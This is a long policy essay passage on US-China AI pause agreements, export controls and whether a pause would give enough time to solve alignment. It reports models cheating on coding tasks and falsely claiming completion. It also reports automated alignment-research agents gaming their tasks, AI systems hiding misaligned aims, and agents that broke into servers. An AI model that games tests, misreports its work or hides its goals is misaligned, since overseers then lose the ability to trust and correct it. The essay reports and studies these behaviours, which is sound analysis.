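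If a deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if no one had signed, because of the computing power stored up under it. Davidson calls this "dry tinder". *AI 2040* would let chip production grow up to fourfold a year. If the total chip stock grew at that rate, it would be 64 times larger after three years. By the earlier rough rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, research would be eight times faster, and two years of work would take three months. Countries would have accumulated chips without a deal too, but they would have used them along the way and met the dangers of more capable AI more gradually.

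Davidson adds that a shortage of compute might otherwise have prevented a sudden explosion in capabilities. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without an agreement, 2% if an agreement lasts and 30% if it collapses. If the chance of collapse is c, the risk after signing is 2% + 28% × c, which is below 10% only if c is less than about 29%. Someone who puts the three risks at 30%, 5% and 40% should accept a chance of collapse of up to about 71%. People who consider the present race very dangerous can therefore reasonably support a fragile agreement that others should reject.

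A collapse could be less dangerous than Davidson's argument suggests, because the danger depends on how much researchers know about alignment as well as on the speed of the race. If they had five productive years before the collapse, they would know much more when the race began, and governments might choose not to race at full speed. But governments would have to use the methods that researchers had developed, while each feared that the other would finish first.

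Under Plan A, each side threatens to destroy the other's data centres if it breaks the deal, so a government would have much less to gain from breaking it. *AI 2040* also limits the number of robots, because they could help a country rebuild its chip factories quickly.

This kind of deterrence is hard to get right. Each side needs to notice a breach and act before the other has finished, perhaps within days. If a government could protect its own chips by attacking first, it would have a reason to do so in any crisis, even one that began with a false alarm. Each side would therefore need a means of destruction that survives a first attack, as nuclear powers do. Economies would also depend heavily on the data centres by then, so a threat to destroy them might not be believable, and carrying it out could start a war. Charges or switches installed in advance would be less provocative than missiles,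 but thieves, hackers or a misaligned AI might set them off.

A simpler solution is to limit the production of chips as well as their use. The parties would give up some economic growth, but a government that left would have to build factories before it could race. The parties could also wait for better ways to build trust. *AI 2040* expects reliable lie detection by 2037, after which a government that refused to let its officials take the test would look guilty. This is speculative, and in the scenario lie detection arrives eight years after the deal begins.

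### The case against treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) welcome dialogue but argue that the United States should accept no binding limits. They write that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian states will not be bound. In their view, nuclear materials can be monitored because they are scarce and bulky, while advanced AI is getting cheaper to train. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code to check compliance, and rivals are very unlikely to grant it. They warn that if the United States limits its industry anyway, others will catch up or overtake it.

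Their case is stronger still if one country can cheat more easily than the other. An American company that broke a treaty would have to deceive its own employees, reporters, courts and Congress. A Chinese project with the government's support would face far fewer obstacles. Suppose either country would gain 100 by cheating undetected and lose 50 if caught, and that the chance of being caught is 90% in the United States and 50% in China. The United States would comply and China would cheat. American researchers would then slow down while the covert project continued, and the agreement would gain less time than it appeared to.

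Some of McBride and Thierer's argument is out of date. They cite China's refusal to sign a nonbinding document on military AI as evidence that it would not join, but Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that China will now accept at least an informal principle on the subject. Inspectors can also verify some limits without seeing any code, by counting chips and measuring power.

McBride and Thierer also treat a treaty almost as if the United States were deciding to slow down alone. If the United States and its rival verifiably slow down by the same proportion, the United States stays the same number of steps ahead while the agreement lasts. The rival can catch up if it cheats or if the limits hold back only the leader, so the risk of losing the lead depends mainly on how well the treaty is drafted and verified.

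The sceptics' claim about cheating is broader than the historical record supports. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but it destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty under frequent inspection. According to the United States, Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned, after regular inspections had ended in 2001. Governments that take the sceptics seriously should therefore not slow AI development just because other states have signed an agreement, and should tie each reduction to inspections that are already running.

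## Using export controls before and within an agreement

An agreement to limit AI would need the consent of China, which US export controls hold back. The controls could make China more willing to sign, and the United States could offer to relax them in return for limits. If talks failed, the controls would still protect some of the American lead. But they could also convince Beijing that the United States talks about safety to keep China behind, or convince Washington that it can win without a deal.

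### Controls as leverage

According to the leverage argument, a country's willingness to sign an agreement depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. China has little reason to accept limits if it expects to draw level, but it gains from stopping the race if it expects to lose. Supporters of the argument compare easing export controls before a deal to disarming before an arms treaty.

IFP wants the United States to extend its lead partly for this reason. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the compute ratio to well over 100 to one, and IFP cites an industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to the lead. In the best case, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute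 ratio, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 would double the lead to 16 months, and countering distillation would bring it to 23, so IFP's figure is possible if every measure works. But the ratio would rise slowly, because China would keep the chips it already has. Even counting only new chips, Epoch AI doesn't expect Nvidia to outproduce Huawei by 100 to one until 2028, a year after some forecasters expect AI to replace companies' human researchers.

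A larger lead also changes what the leader wants. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that losing control of AI costs each country 200. If the chance of losing control is 10% and the United States wins with probability w, racing is worth

90w − 20 to the United States and 90(1 − w) − 20 to China.

The table compares racing with two possible deals. An equal deal is worth 40 to each country, and an unequal one is worth 60 to the United States and 20 to China.

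| Situation | Racing is worth (US / China) | Equal deal | Unequal deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even race (w = 50%) | 25 / 25 | Both sign | China refuses |
| Controls give the US an 80% chance of winning | 52 / −2 | The US refuses | Both sign |
| The same, but the chance of losing control is 20% | 24 / −24 | Both sign | Both sign |

In this example, the controls reduce China's prospects by as much as they improve America's, so they change the terms of a deal without widening the range of deals both countries would accept. Stronger evidence of danger makes racing worse for both countries, and so makes a deal easier on any terms. The leverage argument therefore works only if the United States uses its advantage to get better terms, rather than as a reason not to bargain. The Cairo Review describes how American policymakers combined slowing China down with helping US companies reach human-level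 AI first, which suggests a real danger that the United States will choose not to bargain.

China might also refuse unequal terms even if it were losing the race badly. Its official history teaches that foreign powers exploited a technologically backward China for a century before 1949, and its leaders have since watched the country catch up in one industry after another. Nuclear history gives this objection some support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb, and signed SALT I after it had built a comparable arsenal. Two cases are not conclusive, but they do not suggest that a large lead is enough to produce an agreement.

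American experts disagreed about these arguments in May 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, argues that the United States should widen its lead as far as possible, write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Paul Triolo, a consultant, replies that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and theft will make technical talks on safety harder.

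For export controls to push China toward an agreement, the United States needs to say what China must do to have them eased. Neither the Biden administration, which imposed the controls, nor the Trump administration presented them as a way to get a joint slowdown, so China has no reason to think that accepting limits on AI development would end them. The United States could instead propose an agreement and announce that it would ease the controls if China complied and tighten them if China refused. Western governments similarly linked their sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine.

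### Chinese objections

Chinese officials have raised the controls in the AI talks from the start. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, they objected strongly to American restrictions, including those on chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. The meeting achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese diplomats wanted the controls lifted.

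Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that American efforts to blockade China's technology had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping made a broader complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, urging countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI.

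These are complaints rather than conditions. China held the September dialogue with the controls in force. The terms it signalled beforehand, as described in Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), did not mention lifting chip controls. Afterwards, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, warned Washington against an "iron curtain" around AI but called the talks proof that the two countries could cooperate (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026)). The controls evidently do not stop China from talking. China would give up much more by accepting limits, and the state-linked post that Bloomberg quotes was hostile to the idea, calling American proposals "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies".

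Chinese scholars expect U.S.-China cooperation to avoid chips. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that advanced chips and core model capabilities are unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon, but the two countries could work together on safety tests and accident warnings. Xiao Qian argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that if each side sees every AI advance as the other's loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when it is most necessary. Her institute, Tsinghua CISS, worries that each new restriction leads to another and could undermine the dialogue. It also criticises Beijing for not publishing its own clear agenda.

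### Keeping the two issues apart

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China's foreign ministry responded to his September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his ideas a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

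His position is consistent as long as coordination means sharing test methods and reporting accidents, because both countries gain from these whatever happens to chip sales. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping such coordination separate from chip sales for this reason. It proposes that technical experts exchange methods regularly, without either side making concessions in return, and warns against using safety talks to hold back Chinese models. McGuire also wants to keep chip controls out of the talks, although he would tighten the controls. The Center for American Progress warned before the September dialogue that complaints about chips and distillation could take up all of its time.

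Export controls and an agreement can no longer be kept separate once the two governments discuss binding limits. An agreement that caps training or registers data centres helps decide how much compute each country may use, as the controls already do. If China agreed to slow down by the same proportion as the United States while the United States kept cutting China's chip supply, China would be agreeing to fall further behind. Amodei's combination is therefore a reasonable way to begin talks, but probably cannot be the final form of an agreement on pacing.

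### The value of controls if talks fail

Anyone who thinks an agreement unlikely has a strong reason to keep the controls, because the lead may then be the main source of research time. Anyone who thinks one is within reach should care more about improving its chances. Suppose that an agreement would gain A months and that, without one, the controls would give the leader B extra months, which it would use for safety with probability u. If the chance of an agreement is q while the controls stay, dropping them gains time on average only if it raises that chance by more than

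(1 − q) × u × B ÷ A.

B was 8 months in the worked example at the start. If u is 50% and q is 10%, dropping the controls must raise the chance of an agreement by more than 15 percentage points if the agreement would gain 24 months, or by more than 6 points if it would gain 60 months. People who want a long pause can therefore justify taking more risks for diplomacy than people who want a year or two. The hardest part is knowing whether dropping the controls would raise the chance of an agreement, since doing so would also remove leverage.

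### Chips that inspectors can count

Whether controls make an agreement easier to verify depends on what they restrict. Controls on chipmaking machines help because they keep production in a few known factories. The Institute for Progress also wants the US Bureau of Industry and Security to keep a registry of who holds American chips, which inspectors could later compare with a country's declarations.

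Controls on finished chips can make inspections harder if they drive buyers to smugglers, because smuggled chips are much harder to trace. A government that expects to need inspections should therefore control chipmaking machines tightly, enforce its chip rules well and license chips only for data centres it can inspect.

The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would eventually weaken both the controls and an agreement. The United States cannot withhold chips that China makes for itself, and American sales records would not show how many of them China had. This will take time, because Cai expects pressure to raise costs first and produce substitutes later. She also warns that pressure could entrench the gap if Chinese companies only duplicate one another's work. The United States therefore has some years to use its leverage, but if it waits too long, it could have less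 to offer China and would have to find more Chinese-made chips to verify an agreement.

### Relaxing controls as an offer

The idea of offering China access to chips in exchange for safety commitments dates back at least to the Geneva talks. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) suggested that a credible Chinese commitment to reducing AI risks would address many of the American reasons for the export controls. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has since proposed loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. According to Domino Theory, he calls them "an act of aggression" and points out that China built powerful AI anyway.

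Singer rejects any such deal. He thinks both countries now have their own reasons to manage extreme risks, and wants them to start with methods for testing models. His objection is convincing if China would offer only promises, because a chip works for years, while a promise to test models more carefully requires little of China and is hard to enforce. The objection is weaker if an agreement limits training and allows inspections, because the extra chips could then be restricted to data centres that inspectors visit.

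Chips may also be a less attractive offer to China than Americans assume. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the H200. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance writes that the conditions surrounding this year's chip deals have increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Adding location checks to chips would probably make those fears worse. Chipmaking machines would be of more lasting value to China because they would help it do without foreign suppliers, but the United States could not reverse that concession if the deal collapsed.

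Even discussing whether to ease export controls in exchange for concessions can weaken the controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments accept lost sales to match American rules, and they have less reason to do so if they expect Washington to drop those rules in the next trade deal. Companies that expect the rules to be eased also have a reason to keep their Chinese customers waiting until that happens.

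China now has its own AI export controls to bargain with. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The restrictions would apply to models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not to remote use through a programming interface. Each new restriction adds to the hostility between China and the United States, but the two governments could also relax their controls together, which both could defend at home more easily than a one-sided concession.

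### Controls against countries that stay out

Under MIRI's draft agreement, export controls would shift from China to countries that refused to sign. China, as a member, would join the United States in denying those countries chips and chipmaking machines. The MIRI Technical Governance Team compares this to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and argues that it would let an agreement work before every state had joined.

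A country outside the agreement could not buy advanced chips, because members would not sell them. Renting them secretly would be difficult, because members would monitor the use of their own chips. The country could not easily make them if the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain had joined. Its existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. It would also struggle to hire foreign experts, because members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere.

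The MIRI team also wants members to reward countries for joining. Members would share access to their computing clusters for beneficial uses and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. They would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. If one of those countries approached superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks on the project, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

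Export controls could also improve safety by limiting the number of countries in the AI race. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, describes the fear that exports could turn a race between two countries into one among three or four, which would be harder to manage. Denying chips to countries outside an agreement would reduce that danger, provided that countries with large stocks of chips had already joined.

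The MIRI team accepts that an outsider could keep improving its algorithms, but expects that a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Suppose an outsider loses 10% of its chips each year and cannot replace them. After five years it has 59% left. If better algorithms still triple the value of each chip every year, its effective compute has grown about 143-fold, but if they add only 20% a year, it has grown by less than half. Denying chips therefore works for decades only if research also slows sharply outside the coalition.

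North Korea is a discouraging example because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with that failure so far, but a single country with a misaligned superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. However, the chip supply chain is so narrow that members of an agreement could cut off a country's supply of chips more completely than its supply of uranium.

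The coalition would also include countries from rival alliances. Ng and Chan report that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States leads a rival supply-chain group, Pax Silica, whose members include Japan, Britain and India. China has promised its partners more access to AI, and would have to threaten to withhold it from any that refused to sign the coalition's agreement. China and the United States could each use their group to recruit other countries, since most countries with many chips depend on trade with at least one of the two.

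The draft treats a member that leaves much like an outsider. For 12 months it must help dismantle or disable its chip clusters, and the other members may still act against it if it then races to build superintelligence. These terms would close the gap left by a six-month notice period, at least for small members, but the others would have great difficulty enforcing them if the United States or China withdrew.

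### Which should come first

The United States could tighten its controls and negotiate later, relax them in stages as China carries out a deal, or relax them first as a sign of goodwill.

| Order | What must be true | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Controls first, then a deal | The lead grows before dangerous AI arrives, China prefers unequal terms to losing, and the US still wants a deal when it is further ahead | Chinese chip output rises quickly, Beijing answers with controls of its own, or Washington loses interest in limits as its lead grows |
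| A deal that relaxes controls in stages | Both sides can check each step, China wants what is on offer, and Congress and allies let the US deliver it | Inspectors get in late, licensed chips leave the declared data centres, or Congress blocks a promised sale |
| Concessions first | Distrust is what keeps China from signing, and China responds before the extra compute matters | Chinese models catch up while Beijing still refuses to discuss limits or inspections |

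Imposing export controls before seeking an agreement is closest to current policy. Four years after the first chip controls, this approach has produced talks but no limits on development. It also sets no point at which to negotiate, because a government with an eight-month lead can always hope to extend it to twelve. To avoid this, the US government would have to decide in advance when to offer an agreement, for example once AI systems ran most of a company's experiments without human review.

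Those who favour making concessions first reply that the United States has plenty of leverage even without chip controls, and that trust is much scarcer. Relations between the two countries have recovered before, but it took about half a century to go from fighting each other in Korea in the early 1950s to the United States granting China permanent normal trade relations in 2000. The closest recent test came in January 2026, when the United States loosened its H200 export rules. The two countries then resumed their dialogue on AI but agreed to no limits on development. This is weak evidence, because Washington attached a 25% duty and never presented the change as a step towards an agreement.

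Relaxing controls in stages limits what either side can lose. China might register a tenth of its data centres and admit inspectors, and the United States would then license a batch of chips for those sites. If a batch added 10% to China's compute and China then stopped cooperating, the American lead would shrink by ln 1.1 ÷ ln 12 of a year, or about two weeks. Doubling China's compute at once would shrink the lead by more than three months.

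The United States should ease export controls in stages, starting with concessions it can take back. It could first let Chinese companies rent more computing power, since the owner can cut off access. It could then allow chip sales to inspected data centres, and consider allowing sales of chipmaking machines only after years of compliance. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a sliding scale that would set chip controls by performance and still protect the most advanced technology. The scale is meant to keep American companies in the Chinese market, but negotiators could also use it to define the steps of a deal.

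This order has the best chance of getting both sides to keep their commitments, but it depends on inspections that do not exist yet. Until they do, the United States has good reason to keep its controls on chipmaking machines. It could already tell China which limits and inspections it would have to accept before the controls are first relaxed, and China's answer would show whether the controls give it a reason to sign.

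## Judging whether a long pause could solve alignment

Export controls and agreements can give researchers time, but researchers still have to solve alignment. Whether a pause would be long enough depends on how much they have to achieve and what resources they have besides time.

### What "solved" could mean

The weakest standard for solving alignment is that a model behaves well in tests. Developers already work towards this by measuring how often a model lies or helps with harmful requests, then training it to do so less. A stricter standard is that the model also behaves well in situations no test covered, and after further training on other tasks. The strictest is that people have good reason to trust a system whose work they cannot check.

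Carlsmith reserves the word for something close to the last of these, getting the main benefits of superintelligent agents safely. He points out that humanity could also avoid the problem by never building such agents, or could build them but use only some of their abilities. But he sees both mainly as stages on the way to a full solution, because giving up the benefits forever could be an enormous loss and a permanent ban would be hard to sustain.

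Good test results alone do not justify that kind of trust. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that a very capable misaligned system might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Developers would then see the failure only when it was too late to correct.

Current models don't fully meet even the first standard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own tests from spring 2026. When given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

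In August, Anthropic searched about 1,600 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 doing alignment research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The lower figure does not show a trend, because the tasks were possible and a second AI checked the work. It would also still be a high rate for an unsupervised AI workforce, amounting to 24,000 attempts to cheat per million assignments.

### What research needs besides time

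Some alignment research has to happen in sequence, because one discovery suggests the next question. Adding researchers speeds up the work that can proceed in parallel, but few are available. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. A pause of several years would give universities time to train more researchers.

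Researchers also need compute for experiments. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer whose compute doubles every six months. A safety team with a constant 5% share can run twice as many experiments after six months. A pause that stopped the growth in chips would prevent this gain unless the team's share rose.

Finally, researchers need capable models, both to study and to help with the research. Nobody can learn much about deception from a model that is unable to deceive. And AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of both people and years. Suppose a research programme would take people a years of thinking and b years of waiting for experiments. If AI thinks k times as fast, the programme takes

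a ÷ k + b years.

If solving alignment required 40 years of human thinking and 5 years of experiments, people would need 45 years, while AI that thinks 100 times as fast would need 5.4. Experiments would take up almost all of those 5.4 years, so even faster thinking would hardly help, but extra compute would.

The main proposals would provide very different amounts of these inputs:

| Input | Halt (MIRI draft) | Supervised climb (Plan A) | Pacing |
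|---|---|---|---|
| Years of work in sequence | Decades, if the halt lasts | About ten | Perhaps one or two |
| People | Time to train many more, but new training methods need permission | Time to train more, with access to published methods | About as many as today |
| Compute for experiments | Existing and new chips in monitored sites, but no training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A growing supply | A larger share than today |
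| Capable models to study | Those that already exist | Up to the level of top human experts | New ones, somewhat later than otherwise |
| AI systems as researchers | Existing models, perhaps with limits on their use | Very large numbers of expert-level systems | Steadily better ones |

The halt would give researchers the most years but restrict nearly every other research input. Its governing council could allow exceptions for important safety experiments, but researchers would have to persuade officials that each experiment was safe enough. Pacing would leave researchers with good models and more compute but little extra time. Plan A would provide more of every input than pacing, but it would involve building systems that might be dangerous.

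### How many years

Much of the disagreement about the length of a pause is about how quickly researchers would learn. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a simple way to express this. Each unit of safety knowledge divides the monthly danger of catastrophe by about 2.7, at every later level of capability. With no slowdown, the model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. If researchers gain r units a year during n extra years before the dangerous period, the chance falls to about

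1 − e^(−1.39 × e^(−rn)).

Gan sets r at about 1.03. The table compares that rate with two slower ones but leaves out the danger from existing models during the pause.

| Extra years | Gan's rate | One fifth of it | One twentieth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 68% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 39% | 66% |
| 10 | Below 0.1% | 16% | 56% |
| 30 | Below 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |

At Gan's rate, a one-year pause roughly halves the risk of catastrophe and a five-year pause nearly removes it. At a twentieth of that rate, even a 30-year pause leaves a one-in-four risk. Nobody has measured the true rate. Gan chose his so that a one-year pause would cut the risk to about 40%, a target taken from a worked example by the group behind Plan A. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn about today's systems will protect people from much stronger ones.

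Amodei expects researchers to learn quickly, calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. That is a good reason to expect progress on the kinds of misbehaviour that current models show, but less reason to expect that a year or two would be enough to align superintelligence. Amodei claims only that the time could greatly reduce the risk.

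Scher and colleagues think alignment is probably hard and that nobody can yet be confident of a solution. They point out that developers have not solved far easier problems, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards. They therefore want an agreement that could last for decades. Governments would also need time for other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. These are strong reasons to make such a long pause possible, but they do not show that researchers will need that much time.

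According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think even today's human geniuses are not intelligent enough to solve alignment. They want to use a pause to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for those people to do the research. If the method worked only on embryos, the children would first need about twenty years to grow up.

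An alternative is whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated researchers could think quickly and be copied many times, as AI researchers could. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology, and he expects slow biological experiments to delay it even with AI's help. Enhanced or emulated people might also seek power. They would probably have to experiment on AI systems eventually, which would bring back many of the original risks.

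Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen judge a slowdown by how much useful safety work it allows, not only by its length. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that a few months would probably be too short, as would even a decade if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, as good as human ones and thinking 100 times as fast, could solve the problem in a few years. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so a billion of them would be less useful than a billion different people, but each could still do 300 years of sequential thinking in three years.

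A slowdown can also reduce risk by letting developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Many current models reason in written words, which people can read for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned only in internal numbers might be more efficient but harder to monitor. In a race, a company that refused to build such a model would risk falling behind. Under an agreement, every company could refuse and use more compute to make up for the lost efficiency.

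Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He does not expect the world to solve alignment in time on its present course. If the alignment work was not finished, Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely.

Carlsmith takes a middle position. He treats restraint as one of three things that make AI development safe, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. If the world could coordinate well, he would want at least a few years of restraint and possibly many more. But he doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades, so he wants them to allow alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

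A survey of researchers might show how common these views are. Plan A intended to survey them on how the chance of success rises with the years of lead available for safety, but no results appear to have been published.

Governments may not be able to sustain a pause for a decade, even if researchers need that long. In Gan's model, the countries' compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would need less and less time to overtake the others. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs less than 6 after two years. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worthwhile for both sides for 18.9 months. If both also do safety research that the other can verify, that rises to 25.5 months, because the agreement is worth more to them and a secret advance is less tempting. Without this research, halving the cost of monitoring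 would extend the 18.9 months to 31.8.

All of these are shorter than the five years for which Plan A would hold AI at expert level. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country values, but there is a real trade-off, because more chips let safety researchers run more experiments and also make the agreement easier to break.

### The case against any pause

Some critics see no danger that would justify a pause. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, many critics of the plan think superintelligence is far away. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted there, objects instead that superintelligence would not make a system nearly all-powerful. If either view is right, governments would give up a lot for little benefit. The first view has become harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of AI research. The second is harder to test in advance, but a system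 would not have to be all-powerful to cause a catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from all-powerful, and they still broke into another company's servers.

Semafor reports that supporters of rapid AI development also dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. That is a weak objection to Plan A, because a pause can be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is well below 100%.

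Others think superintelligence may come soon but that aligning it will be fairly easy. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents or governments have over a person, because developers can inspect and change every weight and test the system as often as they like. This advantage helps explain why training makes most models useful and polite. But developers can see every weight without understanding what the weights do. OpenAI had full control over the weights in the training run that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and it still reinforced the wrong behaviour.

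Belrose also argued that year that a pause would probably backfire. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, had published an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Belrose replied that alignment researchers learn by trial and error on the best models, so a pause would deprive them of the evidence they needed. Compute would accumulate during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Belrose added that a realistic pause would cover only some countries, so development would move to the others.

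The first of these arguments was strong in 2023, and Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense then. It is a much weaker objection to pausing now, because researchers have models that cheat, conceal and coordinate, and have hardly begun to explain why the models do this. The argument now supports pausing at a high level of capability, though it still counts against an agreement that would take capable models away from safety researchers.

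The effect of compute accumulated during a pause is less obvious. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which researchers learn nothing. If compute doesn't grow, such a pause only adds to the risk, because people are exposed to the existing model for longer. If compute does grow, the developer resumes with more of it and spends less time in the later, more dangerous stages. In the paper's example, a pause without learning reduces the total risk if it starts before month 12.8 of the period in which AI takes over AI research, and increases it if it starts later.

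That result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from building new models. If it more than doubles the danger, for instance because people have no time to notice a failure, accumulated compute could make even an early pause harmful. The world also has far more compute in 2026 than it had in 2023, which makes this part of Belrose's case more serious.

Her objection about other countries will still apply until the United States and China agree to pause together.

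### What AI researchers have achieved so far

Hopes for a short pause depend heavily on AI doing much of the alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an encouraging experiment in April. In the experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers measured how much of the strong model's potential this brought out:

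share of gap recovered = (strong model's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score).

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. If the teacher scored 60 and the best possible score was 80, the human method would bring the strong model to 64.6 and the AI method to 79.4. The percentages are shares of a gap on one set of chat tasks, so they do not mean AI made a model 97% better aligned.

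The AI researchers worked for a total of 800 hours, many more than two people could work in a week, and cost about $18,000. They did best when each copy started from a different suggestion. Without different suggestions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

The agents' best method transferred only partly to other work. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on its publicly released model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence that automated research fails on larger models. But the result does suggest that the agents had partly exploited peculiarities of the small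 models they worked with.

They also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code would work, but ran them instead. The human researchers caught these tricks and excluded the results.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. The agents improved the scores on all ten without a significant loss on three tests of general ability. Their best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. The methods also worked on tests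 the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the six people who worked on it. But according to Anthropic, the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. The result therefore shows the value of cheap, rapid trial and error more than any superior insight.

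Most of the agents' ideas were also not new. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own honest answers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, so they may not need much guidance on problems like these. But they still depend on people to choose the problem and build the tests.

In the trial most relevant to a pause, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had 60 hours to correct a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If each generation of AI could align the next in this way, alignment research might keep up with capabilities. However, the scores cover only the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and Chen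 and colleagues stress that the finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

The experiments also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a narrower title, adds that the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that AI can do this work. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that AI can speed up research on failures that people can already measure.

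### Problems whose answers are hard to grade

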